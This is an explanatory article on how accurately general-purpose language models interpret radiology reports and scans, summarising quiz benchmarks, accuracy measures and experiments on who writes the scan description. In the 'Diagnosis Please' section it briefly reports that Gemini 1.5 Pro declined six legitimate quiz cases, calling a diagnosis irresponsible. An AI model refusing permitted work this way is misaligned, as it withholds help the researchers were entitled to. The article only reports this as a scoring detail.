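# How reliably general-purpose language models interpret medical imaging results

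## From scan to report: what a language model is given

A general-purpose language model is a program that reads and writes text and is built for many tasks, with no special training for radiology. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, which run ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text. Patients and doctors use them to interpret medical imaging, which includes X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Some paste in the written report of a scan and ask what it means, while others upload the scan itself. These are different tasks, because a report already contains the interpretation of a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans.

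Asking chatbots about imaging results is common, though nobody has a good count of how many people do it. In a March 2026 poll by the health-policy organisation KFF, 32% of US adults had used AI for health information or advice of any kind in the past year (Tanatarova, *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare*, 2026). *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) lists understanding test results among the uses. Patients now view nearly half of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does (Imaging Technology News, *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First*, 2026), and OpenAI has opened a dedicated space in ChatGPT for medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). Doctors use the same products. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) found widespread use of consumer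 chatbots on difficult scans among radiology trainees and practising radiologists, but they asked only ten people.

### The reporting chain

A scan becomes a report in five steps. A machine acquires the images. A radiologist then looks for anything abnormal (detection), describes what is visible (the findings), judges what it probably means (the impression) and, where it helps, advises on what to do next (the recommendation). *Structured reporting* explains that radiologists learn to look in a systematic order and describe things as they see them, and only then to write an impression that answers the referring doctor's question. Some fields have stricter layouts. BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's system for breast imaging, requires the relevant history, the reason for the examination, the findings, an overall impression and a numbered category of suspicion, according to *How to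 improve your breast cancer program*. *Assessment of the Response to Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography Report Recommendations* explains that a recommendation may be meant to settle an uncertainty, confirm a diagnosis or follow up an incidental finding. The finished report has legal weight, and *Radiology reporting* defines it as committing the radiologist to an official interpretation of one examination.

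For example, a patient with sudden chest pain has an X-ray that shows a small pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, at the top (apex) of the left lung. The edge of the lung appears as a hair-thin white line with no lung markings beyond it, among the edges of the ribs and collarbone. Detection means noticing that line. The radiologist then writes "small left apical pneumothorax" in the findings, states in the impression that this probably explains the pain, and recommends a repeat film to see whether the air is spreading.

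Researchers who study language models usually divide this process into seeing what is in the images and reasoning about what someone has seen, though they don't always divide it at the same point. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, separate detecting abnormalities in the images from documenting them. *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* (2026) separates identifying the findings from combining them with the patient's history to form an impression.

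Radiologists' mistakes suggest that spotting an abnormality is harder than interpreting it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* estimates that 60 to 80% of their errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist overlooks something that is visible in retrospect. The other 20 to 40% are cognitive errors, in which the radiologist sees the abnormality but misjudges it. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* repeats these ranges. A program may not fail in the same proportions, but most radiologists' errors occur before there is any text for a language model to read.

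### What the model may receive

A language model can be used at almost any stage after a scan is taken, and the later the stage, the less work is left for it to do.

If the model receives the image, it has to do all the interpretation itself. In the pneumothorax case, it has to find the white line, distinguish it from a rib or a skin fold, place it on the correct side and say what it means. However, people often do some of this work in tests of this kind. A single CT examination can contain hundreds or thousands of images, but Datta and colleagues gave each model one image per case, from which the diagnosis could be made, so whoever chose the image had already decided where to look.

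With text-only input, the model receives the radiologist's written findings and no image, so the radiologist has already done the detection. The model's remaining task depends on how the findings are worded. The description "small left apical pneumothorax" already names the condition, so the model only has to judge its importance. "2 cm nodule with irregular margins in the right upper lobe" leaves the diagnosis open, so the model has to produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. *Incremental Diagnostic Value*, a study by Beijing researchers, tested this second task on 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 first received the written findings with basic patient details, then also the patient's complaint or history, and finally laboratory results as well. In July and August 2025, the models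 named the correct disease in 64 to 78% of cases, depending on the organ and the input. The extra information did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

A full report, which is what a patient usually has, also contains the impression. The model therefore doesn't need to diagnose anything, only to explain, summarise or check the report. It can still do harm by overstating the danger or by getting the laterality wrong, such as by moving the air from the left lung to the right. It can also catch a radiologist's laterality error when the report is inconsistent, with "left" in the findings and "right" in the impression. Of the 18 genuine errors that Kim and colleagues' system of two OpenAI models (o3 and GPT-4.1-nano) found in three collections of reports, nine concerned location.

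Sometimes a language model is given less than a report. A user may type in a measurement, such as "8 mm of air at the left apex", and ask whether it is serious. The answer depends on facts that the measurement leaves out, such as whether the patient is short of breath and whether the gap was 4 mm yesterday. The input may also come from software that a company has trained for one radiographic task. *The Effect of Structured Context on Chest Radiograph Interpretation* contrasts such software with general-purpose models, noting that the software needs a large set of labelled images and can do its task well. Its output might read "pneumothorax: 0.62". A language model that receives this line without the image cannot check it, so any error in the software's output carries over into the model's answer. The model may also treat 0.62 as a 62% probability when the developer did not intend the score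 to be read that way.

Now suppose the radiologist overlooked the white line and wrote "lungs clear, no acute abnormality". Any text-only model, however good, will wrongly tell the patient that the X-ray shows no problem, because that is what the report says. The same limit applies to models that proofread reports. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, an evaluation on Chinese-language reports, covered only errors that a reader could identify from the text, and its stated limitations include the inability to assess whether report and image agree. A proofreading model can catch an omission only if the text reveals it, as when the findings mention a pneumothorax but the impression does not.

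Text-only input is easier, then, because a radiologist has already read the image and chosen what to report. An X-ray can show ribs, vessels, old scars and the shadow of a necklace, and the radiologist leaves out nearly all of this and describes the few things that matter. More experienced radiologists write shorter reports, according to *Structured reporting*, so the model may get the least text from the readers with the best judgement. A short report makes the main point easy to spot, but it gives the model little to work with if the question is about something the radiologist thought not worth mentioning.

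In *Enhancing medical education with AI*, seven models averaged 95% on text questions and 65% on image questions, and all seven scored lower on the image questions, as one would expect. The two sets contained different questions, so some of the 30-point gap may come from harder questions and not from the images. A correct answer to an image question also doesn't prove that the model read the image correctly. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a pregnant woman with an ovarian cyst. The cyst had a nodule in its wall, which can suggest cancer. All four models chose the right answer from five options, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side of the body.

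### Sensitivity, specificity and the rest

Studies score models with several measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose a model checks 1,000 chest X-rays, 20 of which show a pneumothorax. It flags 16 of those 20, and also 49 of the 980 X-rays without one. It also reports 90% confidence in 100 of its answers, 70 of which are right.

| Measure | What it is | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
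| Sensitivity | Share of cases with the condition that the model detects | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Specificity | Share of cases without the condition that the model correctly calls negative | 931 of 980 | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alarms that are true | 16 of 65 | 25% |
| Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right | 90% stated, 70% right | Overconfident by 20 points |

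Sensitivity and specificity describe how often the model is right on films with the condition and on films without it. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is, and it falls when the condition is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 films showed the condition instead of 20, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 80%.

Many papers report plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. In the example it is 94.7%, lower than the 98% that a program would score if it never raised an alarm. Error rates for human readers can also depend on which scans are counted. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites an error rate of about 4% for radiologists in ordinary practice, where many scans are normal, and 33% on films that all contained an abnormality.

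Accuracy also depends on which answers the researchers count as correct. The Beijing study checked answers against the laboratory's examination of the removed tissue, which is about as reliable as a reference gets. Yet the radiologists scored only 60% on naming breast diseases, below all three models. The study counted a report as wrong if it gave a category of suspicion without naming a disease, which breast radiologists often do with good reason. At telling benign from malignant, the same radiologists scored 92% and the models 75 to 81%.

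### Three meanings of "subtle"

Papers on this topic often claim that models do well on obvious cases and badly on subtle ones. "Subtle" can mean at least three things here, and they cause problems for a model at different steps.

Some findings are faint, such as a small pneumothorax. Low contrast with its surroundings makes an abnormality easy to miss, and *Errors in Radiology* adds small size, a hazy "ground-glass" appearance and a central position as reasons why radiologists overlook lung nodules on CT. Faintness makes a finding hard to detect, but it no longer matters once someone has written the finding down. A language model can read "tiny left apical pneumothorax" as easily as "large left pneumothorax". A text-only test therefore cannot show how a model handles faint findings, even if the original images contained them.

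A report's wording may be ambiguous. If the radiologist writes "possible small left apical pneumothorax versus skin fold", a model given the full text can still err by stating that the patient has a pneumothorax or by dismissing the possibility. The right answer preserves the uncertainty and explains how a second film could resolve it.

A case can be hard because the disease is rare. The abnormality may be obvious and clearly described, but it is difficult to know what the pattern means. Datta and colleagues' benchmark shows why it is useful to distinguish this kind of difficulty from that of spotting a faint finding. They argue that real radiology involves subtle findings and ambiguous presentations, but they required each case to have a single unambiguous diagnosis and excluded those with a broad differential. The resulting 50 cases are hard for several reasons, so it takes a look at the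 model's reasoning to tell whether a low score means that it missed something faint or failed to recognise something unusual.

### Models tested and models in use

Most of the models in these studies are not the ones a patient would use today. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced two more in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The Beijing study appeared in 2026 with results from the summer of 2025. Miki and colleagues were unusually quick, testing three models within days of their release in November 2025 and publishing in April 2026. But by the time they ran extra checks in January 2026, Google had already discontinued their baseline model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

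Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the delay across the medical literature by counting the time from the release of the newest model each study named to the study's publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in the second quarter of 2026. Among studies of model families that still receive updates, randomised trials lagged no more than preprints did, which suggests that slow peer review is not the main cause, though only 22 trials fell in that group. Trials as a whole had a longer delay because 62% of them tested a discontinued family. That percentage may partly reflect poor labelling, since the count puts "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, and an author who writes only "ChatGPT" could have used a newer model.

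*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the shortfall in capability instead of months, across 18,574 papers from medicine, law and other fields, using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The typical paper tested a model about 10 points below the best one available at the time of testing, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Only 18% of the full-text papers gave the date of testing, so the researchers estimated most of the dates. Among papers that did give one, the gap was 3.5 points. Cost and access probably explain part of the gap, since a small or free model is easier to run on a thousand reports, but the researchers did not test for causes.

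How much the delay matters depends on the task. It has mattered a great deal for image reading. On successive versions of the Japanese board examination, Miki and colleagues' group recorded scores of 45% for a GPT-4 model from November 2023, about 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85% for Gemini 3 Pro, all within about two years. An older model's failure on images is therefore weak evidence about a current model. Release date is a weaker guide to performance on written reports. Later releases scored higher on average in *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, but models from the same period differed so much that a recent release date did not guarantee a better result.

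## Test cases: diagnosis from findings written by radiologists

Radiology journals have run diagnostic quizzes for decades, and researchers have found them convenient for testing language models. Each case has a short patient history, a description of the images by the radiologist who submitted the case, and a known answer. The researcher gives the model the history and description and asks for a diagnosis. This tests how well the model reasons about findings but not whether it can spot them in the images.

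### "Diagnosis Please"

The best-known series is "Diagnosis Please", a monthly quiz for specialists in the journal *Radiology*. In 2023 GPT-4 solved 54% of 313 cases from it. Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro*, gave three newer models 324 cases published between 1998 and 2023. Two radiologists first removed any sentence that gave the answer away. In May 2024 each model had one attempt at every case and had to name a most likely diagnosis and two alternatives.

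Claude 3 Opus put the right disease first in 54% of cases, GPT-4o in 41% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. Counting the two alternatives as well raised the scores to 62%, 49% and 41%. When a model's first answer was wrong, one of its alternatives was right in only 11 to 17% of cases.

The journal publishes no criteria for a correct answer, so three radiologists judged the answers, and they were strict. In Case 313, a patient with COVID-19 had a clot in a deep vein of the brain. The radiologists marked GPT-4o's answer wrong because it did not connect the clot with the infection, though a more lenient marker might have accepted it. Sonoda and colleagues suggest that the strict marking is one reason GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 had the year before. Gemini also lost six cases by declining to answer, on the grounds that a diagnosis would be irresponsible.

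Two other studies tested GPT-4o in a similar way and got very different results. Asari, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *"This Is a Quiz" Premise Input*, used the "Case of the Week" from the *American Journal of Neuroradiology* and gave the model figure captions instead of a full description. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the diagnostic performance of open source LLMs*, used Eurorad, the European Society of Radiology's library of case reports, and added 60 unpublished brain MRI cases from their own hospital in Munich.

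| Cases | Text supplied | Right answer among GPT-4o's three |
|---|---|---|
| "Case of the Week", 150 cases (Asari and colleagues) | History and figure captions | 30% |
| "Diagnosis Please", 324 cases (Sonoda and colleagues) | History and findings | 49% |
| Munich brain MRI, 60 cases (Kim and colleagues) | Brief history and findings | 77% |
| Eurorad, 1,933 cases (Kim and colleagues) | History and findings | 80% |

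OpenAI released the two versions of GPT-4o in these tests three months apart, so most of the 50-point spread probably comes from the cases, the text and the marking. Another language model, Llama-3-70B, marked the Eurorad answers, and it agreed with radiologists on 88% of a sample. A single figure for "accuracy on radiology cases" therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases were used.

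### What the patient's history adds

The same findings can fit several diseases, and the patient's age and symptoms help to narrow them down. In *Accuracy of large language models in generating differential diagnosis from clinical presentation*, Jung, Phillipi and colleagues (2025) measured how much these details help, using 164 cases from a paediatric radiology textbook. In August 2024 they gave three models the textbook's description of the images, first saying only that the patient was a child, and then adding a sentence of history. They deleted the names of classic radiographic signs, because such a name can be almost enough to identify the diagnosis.

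Given the description alone, the models put the textbook's diagnosis first in 56 to 65% of cases, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Adding the patient's history raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65 to 80% and ChatGPT-4V from 56 to 64%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rise from 62 to 65% was not statistically significant, and it did worse on bone and joint cases. The models matched the textbook's full list of three candidate diseases in only 5 to 10% of cases. This result is harder to interpret, because a radiologist might reasonably choose different alternatives from the textbook's.

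The Beijing study, *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, used real hospital reports and found no significant benefit from adding clinical information. The two studies may not conflict, because a textbook author picks the one sentence of history that matters, whereas the only history the Beijing researchers had for liver and lung cases was the patient's main complaint. In the liver group, all three models gained 7 to 8 percentage points when given both the complaint and the laboratory results. With 101 patients, a real improvement of that size could easily miss statistical significance. Liver cases could also plausibly benefit most, since blood markers such as alpha-fetoprotein are important in diagnosing liver cancer.

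The Beijing scores look less impressive when compared with always giving the most common diagnosis. Of the 92 lung patients, 66 had adenocarcinoma, the most common lung cancer, so answering "adenocarcinoma" every time would have scored 72%. The models scored 69 to 78%. In the breast group, answering "invasive carcinoma" every time would have scored 63%, and the models scored 64 to 68%. The models did clearly better than this strategy only in the liver group, where they scored 64 to 76% and the most common disease made up 48% of cases.

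The models' results on benign disease show the same problem. Depending on the organ, the model and the input, they diagnosed 79 to 100% of the malignant diseases correctly, but only 0 to 53% of the benign ones. GPT-4o diagnosed none of the 24 benign lung lesions correctly and classified at most three as benign. The hospital's radiologists, who could see the images and the patient's records, diagnosed half of them correctly. These were unusually hard cases, because every patient in the study had had surgery, and surgeons seldom remove a lesion that looks typically benign. More than half of the 24 were sclerosing pneumocytomas, rare benign tumours that, like adenocarcinoma in people who have never smoked, mostly affect middle-aged women. The researchers suspect that the models relied on the patient's age and sex and gave the more common disease.

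### One case, from findings to differential

One example is a published question from the Radiological Society of North America about a patient with general symptoms of illness and a mass in the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers. The mass has a low signal, so it looks dark on the scan, and it is associated with the septum, the wall between the two atria. The options are myxoma, papillary fibroelastoma, rhabdomyosarcoma and thrombus (a blood clot).

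Myxoma is the most common tumour that starts in the heart. It usually grows from the septum and can cause fever and weight loss, so it fits the location and the symptoms. A thrombus (clot) can also look dark, but it more often forms in the small pouch at the side of the atrium, typically in a patient with an irregular heartbeat. Papillary fibroelastomas are small and usually sit on a valve. Rhabdomyosarcoma is a rare cancer that tends to invade the heart muscle, and nothing in the description suggests invasion. A sensible differential would therefore list myxoma first and thrombus second, with a recommendation for imaging with contrast dye, which tumours, unlike clots, usually take up.

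The diagnosis in this case depends mostly on the word "septum". If the radiologist had written only "dark mass in the left atrium", thrombus would be a much stronger candidate.

*Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to illustrate radiology Retrieval and Reasoning (RaR), a method that looks up information before a model answers. One model first reduces the question to its key terms. The system then searches the reference site Radiopaedia for each option separately, repeating the search with different terms if necessary. It writes a short report that gives the evidence for and against each option and ends with a neutral conclusion. The model under test reads the report along with the question and picks an answer.

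Wind and colleagues tested RaR on 25 models in July and August 2025, with 104 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy rose from 67% without lookup to 75% with RaR. Most of the gain came from small and mid-sized models. GPT-5 went from 82% to 88% and OpenAI's o3 from 86% to 88%, and neither change was statistically significant. Large models seem to already contain most of the information the search would supply. The search returned fully relevant material for only 46% of the questions, and GPT-5 often answered correctly without it.

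Some of the remaining errors occurred even when the model had the right evidence. Sometimes it relied on a familiar pattern without checking it against that evidence. In other cases it interpreted each finding correctly but failed to combine them into one diagnosis. The questions were not easy, since a radiologist with seven years' experience answered 51% of them correctly unaided and 68% with the retrieved reports. But each question gave four options that included the correct answer, which a patient's report does not do.

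### Newer models on open questions

Tests of newer models that don't provide answer options give lower figures than these. In *Prospective quantitative analysis of hyperparameter and input optimization in GPT-5* (2026), radiologists from five Turkish hospitals gave 86 abdominal cases from Eurorad to GPT-5. The ordinary ChatGPT website version put the correct diagnosis first in 58% of cases when it had two images, the written findings and the history, but in only 12% when it had the images alone, so most of its correct diagnoses depended on the text. When the researchers varied the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, accuracy ranged from 53 to 73%. The 73% is probably a little too high, because they chose the best setting using the same 86 cases on which they reported the result. Patients using the website cannot change this setting.

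The largest test used everyday reports instead of quiz cases. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with downloadable weights to supply the diagnoses for 4,293 brain MRI reports from three Chinese hospitals. Many patients had several conditions, and an answer counted only if it matched the complete list. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the ten, gave the complete list for 72% of patients from the findings as the radiologists had written them. The smallest models did so for about 30%.

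DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 87% when it had the patient's history and a version of the findings that another model had already sorted under fixed headings and aligned with possible diagnoses. Allowing three candidate diagnoses for each abnormality brought the score to 98%. That figure is hard to compare with the 62% for Claude 3 Opus on the "Diagnosis Please" quiz, because the Chinese answer key contained only 16 categories, one of them simply "brain tumour", while a quiz answer could be almost any disease.

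### Where accuracy falls

Accuracy varies by part of the body. Across all 16 models in their Eurorad test, Kim and colleagues found an average accuracy of 63% for heart and blood vessel cases, 61% for abdominal cases and 50% for both breast and musculoskeletal cases. They could not tell whether cases in the lower-scoring fields were harder, had vaguer descriptions or were less well covered in the models' training data.

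The type of disease can affect accuracy more. The review *Trends and Trajectories in the Rise of Large Language Models in Radiology* reports that, on the neuroradiology "Case of the Week", GPT-4 solved only 16% of the cases that were central nervous system tumours and 62% of the others. Different types of brain tumour can look alike on a scan, and a quiz normally requires the exact type. The Chinese hospital study avoided this difficulty by accepting "brain tumour" as an answer.

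Language models do worse on less common diseases in real reports too. *Etiologic classification of suspected MINOCA using cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports* covers patients who seemed to have had a heart attack but had no blocked artery. A language model read their heart MRI reports and detected about 85% of cases of the two most common causes, myocarditis and a true heart attack. It detected only 44% of cases of takotsubo syndrome, a temporary weakening of the heart that often follows stress, while the best human reader detected 89%. The rarer groups contained few patients, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

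Some findings fit more than one disease. *Incremental Diagnostic Value* gives the example of two benign liver growths, hepatic adenoma and focal nodular hyperplasia. Both can take up contrast dye strongly in the first seconds after injection. A central scar helps to separate them, because in focal nodular hyperplasia it typically turns bright on later images. In the cases that went wrong, the models diagnosed focal nodular hyperplasia from the early uptake and its persistence, which the two growths can share, without checking for the late brightening of a scar.

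A similar overlap may explain the weakest result in the brain MRI study. Wang and colleagues scored performance on each disease with a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, where 1 is perfect. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.99 for normal scans but only 0.60 for inflammatory demyelination, the group of diseases that includes multiple sclerosis. Demyelination causes bright spots in the brain's white matter, and so does the ordinary ageing of small blood vessels, which was the most common diagnosis in the collection. But demyelination was also rare, with only 63 cases, which lowered the positive predictive value.

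### Telling the model that it is a quiz

Radiologists who enter a quiz know that the answer is unlikely to be an ordinary stroke. Asari and colleagues wondered whether language models were at a disadvantage because their prompts didn't include this information. In August 2024 they ran their 150 neuroradiology cases twice. The second time, they stated in the prompt that the cases came from a quiz meant to teach specialists about rare diseases, and that "common diseases are less likely to be asked".

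| Model | First answer right, without → with the notice | Right answer among three, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% → 48% | 49% → 53% |
| GPT-4o | 22% → 27% | 30% → 36% |

All four scores rose, and the increases for Claude's first answer and GPT-4o's three answers were statistically significant. With the notice, Claude changed its diagnosis in one case from a lymphoma of the nose and sinuses to the correct one, Rosai-Dorfman disease, a rare disorder of immune cells. But in another case, both models dropped a correct possibility, loss of blood supply to the optic nerve after surgery, when told that they were taking a quiz.

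Bayes' theorem explains why the notice works. Suppose that lymphoma is 50 times as common as Rosai-Dorfman disease among patients with a sinus mass, and that the findings in the report are 10 times as likely with Rosai-Dorfman disease as with lymphoma. In a clinic, the odds are then 50 to 10, or 5 to 1, in favour of lymphoma. If a quiz editor picks the two diseases equally often, the same findings give odds of 10 to 1 in favour of Rosai-Dorfman disease.

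A model can therefore lose marks on a quiz for an answer that would be sensible in a hospital. It can also improve its score by suggesting rare diseases more readily, which is a bad tendency when diagnosing ordinary patients. Asari and colleagues propose making use of the effect by telling the model about the actual setting, such as the type of hospital and how common each disease is there, but they did not test whether this works.

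### Published answers in the training data

The answers to "Diagnosis Please", "Case of the Week" and Eurorad are all online. A model may have read a case and its solution during training, so a correct answer could come from memory instead of reasoning. Researchers call this contamination, and they cannot rule it out directly when a model's training data are secret. The GPT-5 study checked for answers that repeated a case's title or the wording of its official diagnosis. It found no matching titles and two near-matches in wording among the 86 cases, but a model could remember a diagnosis and still phrase it differently.

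A better check is to test models on cases they cannot have seen, as several studies have done. An earlier study cited by Sonoda and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well on "Diagnosis Please" cases from after its training period as on earlier ones. *MedReaMM* (2026), a benchmark of published case reports with images, showed no notable drop in performance on reports from 2025, which its creators assumed were too recent to be in the training data. Wind and colleagues tested 25 models on 65 unpublished examination questions from Munich. Without retrieval, the models averaged 81% on these questions and 67% on the public set, though the Munich questions may have been easier.

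The results on the 60 private brain MRI cases in the table above are mixed evidence of contamination. GPT-4o scored 77% on these cases and 80% on Eurorad, and Llama-3-70B scored 72% and 73%, but the older Llama-2-70B scored 32% and 48%. With only 60 cases, GPT-4o's margin of error was about 15 points either way, so moderate contamination could have gone unnoticed. Two radiologists who read the same 60 descriptions, also without images, scored 75% and 83%.

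These results make it unlikely that the stronger models rely mostly on memory in such cases, though memory may still contribute. To avoid this problem, Cesur, Gunes and colleagues (2026) had specialists invent 100 paediatric brain and spine cases for a test of ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Invented cases cannot be in the training data, but the specialists still knew the diagnosis when they wrote the findings.

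### From quiz to clinic

That last problem is harder to fix than contamination. The radiologist who writes up a case for Eurorad already knows the diagnosis, and Kim and colleagues point out that the choice of terms and emphasis may steer a model towards it. They had to discard 2,894 of the 4,827 reports they downloaded because the text mentioned or suggested the diagnosis. A radiologist reporting a new scan doesn't know which detail will turn out to matter, and may write three lines on harmless cysts and half a line on the important finding, or leave it out. Radiologists also wrote all the descriptions in these tests, and a less expert reader would give the model less useful information.

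Using hospital reports removes some of the hindsight, but researchers still tend to exclude awkward cases. The Beijing researchers excluded 317 lung cases because the reports were incomplete or ambiguous. Wang and colleagues excluded patients whose diagnosis remained uncertain and scans meant for comparison with an earlier one. Both exclusions make sense for marking answers right or wrong, but uncertain findings and changes since the last scan are among the things patients and doctors most often need help with. The best answer in these cases may be that nobody can tell yet.

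Quiz collections also contain almost no normal scans, so they cannot measure how often a model would raise a false alarm about a healthy person. The Chinese brain MRI study did include 300 normal scans, and DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on these than on any other category. This is only partly reassuring, because a radiologist had already written that each scan was normal. Reports that describe something real but harmless are a harder test. The closest evidence comes from the Beijing lung group, where GPT-4o mistook at least 21 of 24 benign lesions for cancer.

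## Experiments that change who or what describes the scan

In the quizzes, every model read the same description of a scan, usually written by a radiologist who already knew the diagnosis, so the results can't show how much of the score depends on the description. To measure that, researchers have to keep the scans the same and change or remove the description.

### Images, arrows, history and words

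An early experiment of this kind used 30 difficult brain MRI scans with confirmed diagnoses from a hospital in Munich. In *Impact of Multimodal Prompt Elements on Diagnostic Performance of GPT-4(V)*, Schramm, Preis and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, seven combinations of four kinds of input: up to four images from the scan, arrows pointing to the abnormality, the patient's history, and a written description of the main finding's location, shape, brightness and uptake of contrast dye. For each scan and combination, they asked GPT-4V three times to name three possible diagnoses, which gave 90 answers per combination.

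| What GPT-4V received | Right answer among its three |
|---|---|
| Images with arrows | 2% |
| Images | 4% |
| Images and history | 21% |
| Description | 57% |
| Images and description | 60% |
| History and description | 61% |
| Images with arrows, history and description | 68% |

GPT-4V did far better with every combination that included a written description than with any that didn't. The differences among the four with a description could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that images helped once GPT-4V had the description.

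The arrows didn't help GPT-4V, which suggests that it often could not identify an abnormality even when someone had pointed to it, though it may also have failed to understand the arrows.

The researchers also estimated the separate effect of each input on the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). They estimated that the description multiplied the odds by about 83 and the history by about 3. Images roughly doubled the odds and arrows roughly halved them, but both effects were only just statistically significant. Neither was significant when the researchers also adjusted for how high GPT-4V had ranked the right answer.

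The image scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 57% score for the description alone has the same weakness as the quiz scores. The two trainee radiologists who wrote the descriptions knew the diagnoses, although they avoided terms that would give the answer away.

### Twelve readers and 40 scans

A second experiment by Schramm's group, published in *Radiology* in May 2026, used descriptions by doctors who had to work out the diagnosis themselves. Twelve doctors read the same 40 brain MRI scans. Four were neuroradiologists (specialists in scans of the brain and nervous system), four were radiology residents, and four were neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal training in radiology. Each doctor described the main finding in writing and listed three possible diagnoses.

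GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 then suggested three diagnoses from each doctor's description and the patient's clinical details. Finally, the doctors saw GPT-4.1's suggestions from their own descriptions and could revise their lists. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* gives the results. In this table, an answer counts as right if the correct diagnosis was among the three.

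| Who described the scan | Doctors alone | The three models, from the doctors' descriptions | Doctors after seeing GPT-4.1's suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology and neurosurgery residents | 43.2% | 63.2–67.1% | 62.6% |
| Radiology residents | 59.6% | 71.8–77.6% | 74.4% |
| Neuroradiologists | 83.1% | 78.8–83.8% | 87.5% |

Who described the scan affected accuracy about three times as much as which model read the description. Replacing a neurology or neurosurgery resident's description with a neuroradiologist's raised the models' accuracy by about 16 percentage points, whereas the best and worst models differed by 4 to 6 points on the same descriptions. The preprint of the study, *The Expertise Paradox*, gives a slightly lower accuracy range for the least experienced group, 62.6 to 64.5%, which would make the describer's effect a little larger.

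Independent experts rated the descriptions for correctness and completeness, and both ratings rose with the experience of the person describing the scan. The radiology residents' descriptions were mostly correct but left out more than the neuroradiologists' did. The neurology and neurosurgery residents' descriptions received the lowest ratings for both correctness and completeness.

Even so, their descriptions were better than their diagnoses. These residents listed the right disease for 43% of the scans, while the models did so for about 65% using the residents' descriptions and the clinical details. The residents had often noticed enough to identify the disease but didn't know which diseases fitted what they saw. A language model can supply that knowledge. It could help the neuroradiologists much less, because they already did about as well as the models.

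The doctors' own gains follow the same pattern. After seeing GPT-4.1's suggestions, the neurology and neurosurgery residents gained 19.4 percentage points and the radiology residents gained 14.7. The neuroradiologists gained 4.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Everyone answered first without help and then revised, so part of each gain could come from thinking about the case a second time.

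Two of the cases show that the description can matter for one scan and not for another. GPT-4.1 correctly suggested progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a viral infection of the brain's white matter, from both a neurosurgery resident's description and a neuroradiologist's. In the other case, a subependymal giant cell astrocytoma (a slow-growing tumour next to the brain's fluid-filled spaces), it suggested the right diagnosis only from the neuroradiologist's description, and neither doctor benefited from the model.

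A little training may narrow the gap between users. *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis* reports that a ten-minute tutorial on language models improved radiology residents' performance on the 30 scans from the GPT-4V experiment.

### Routine reports by specialists and generalists

Descriptions written for an experiment may differ from those that doctors write at work. Mitsuyama, Tatekawa and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT's diagnostic performance with radiologists*, used the findings from 150 routine MRI reports on patients awaiting brain tumour surgery at two Japanese hospitals. The radiologists wrote these reports before they knew the laboratory diagnosis. The researchers deleted any diagnosis from the findings, translated them into English and gave them to the May 2023 version of ChatGPT with GPT-4.

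GPT-4 put the right tumour first in 80% of cases when a neuroradiologist had written the report and in 60% when a general radiologist had (a group that included residents and specialists in other parts of the body). But the right tumour was among its three diagnoses almost equally often, in 95% and 93% of cases respectively. Three guesses make a high score easier to reach in this collection, where always listing the three most common tumours (meningioma, pituitary adenoma and schwannoma) would have included the right one in 59% of cases.

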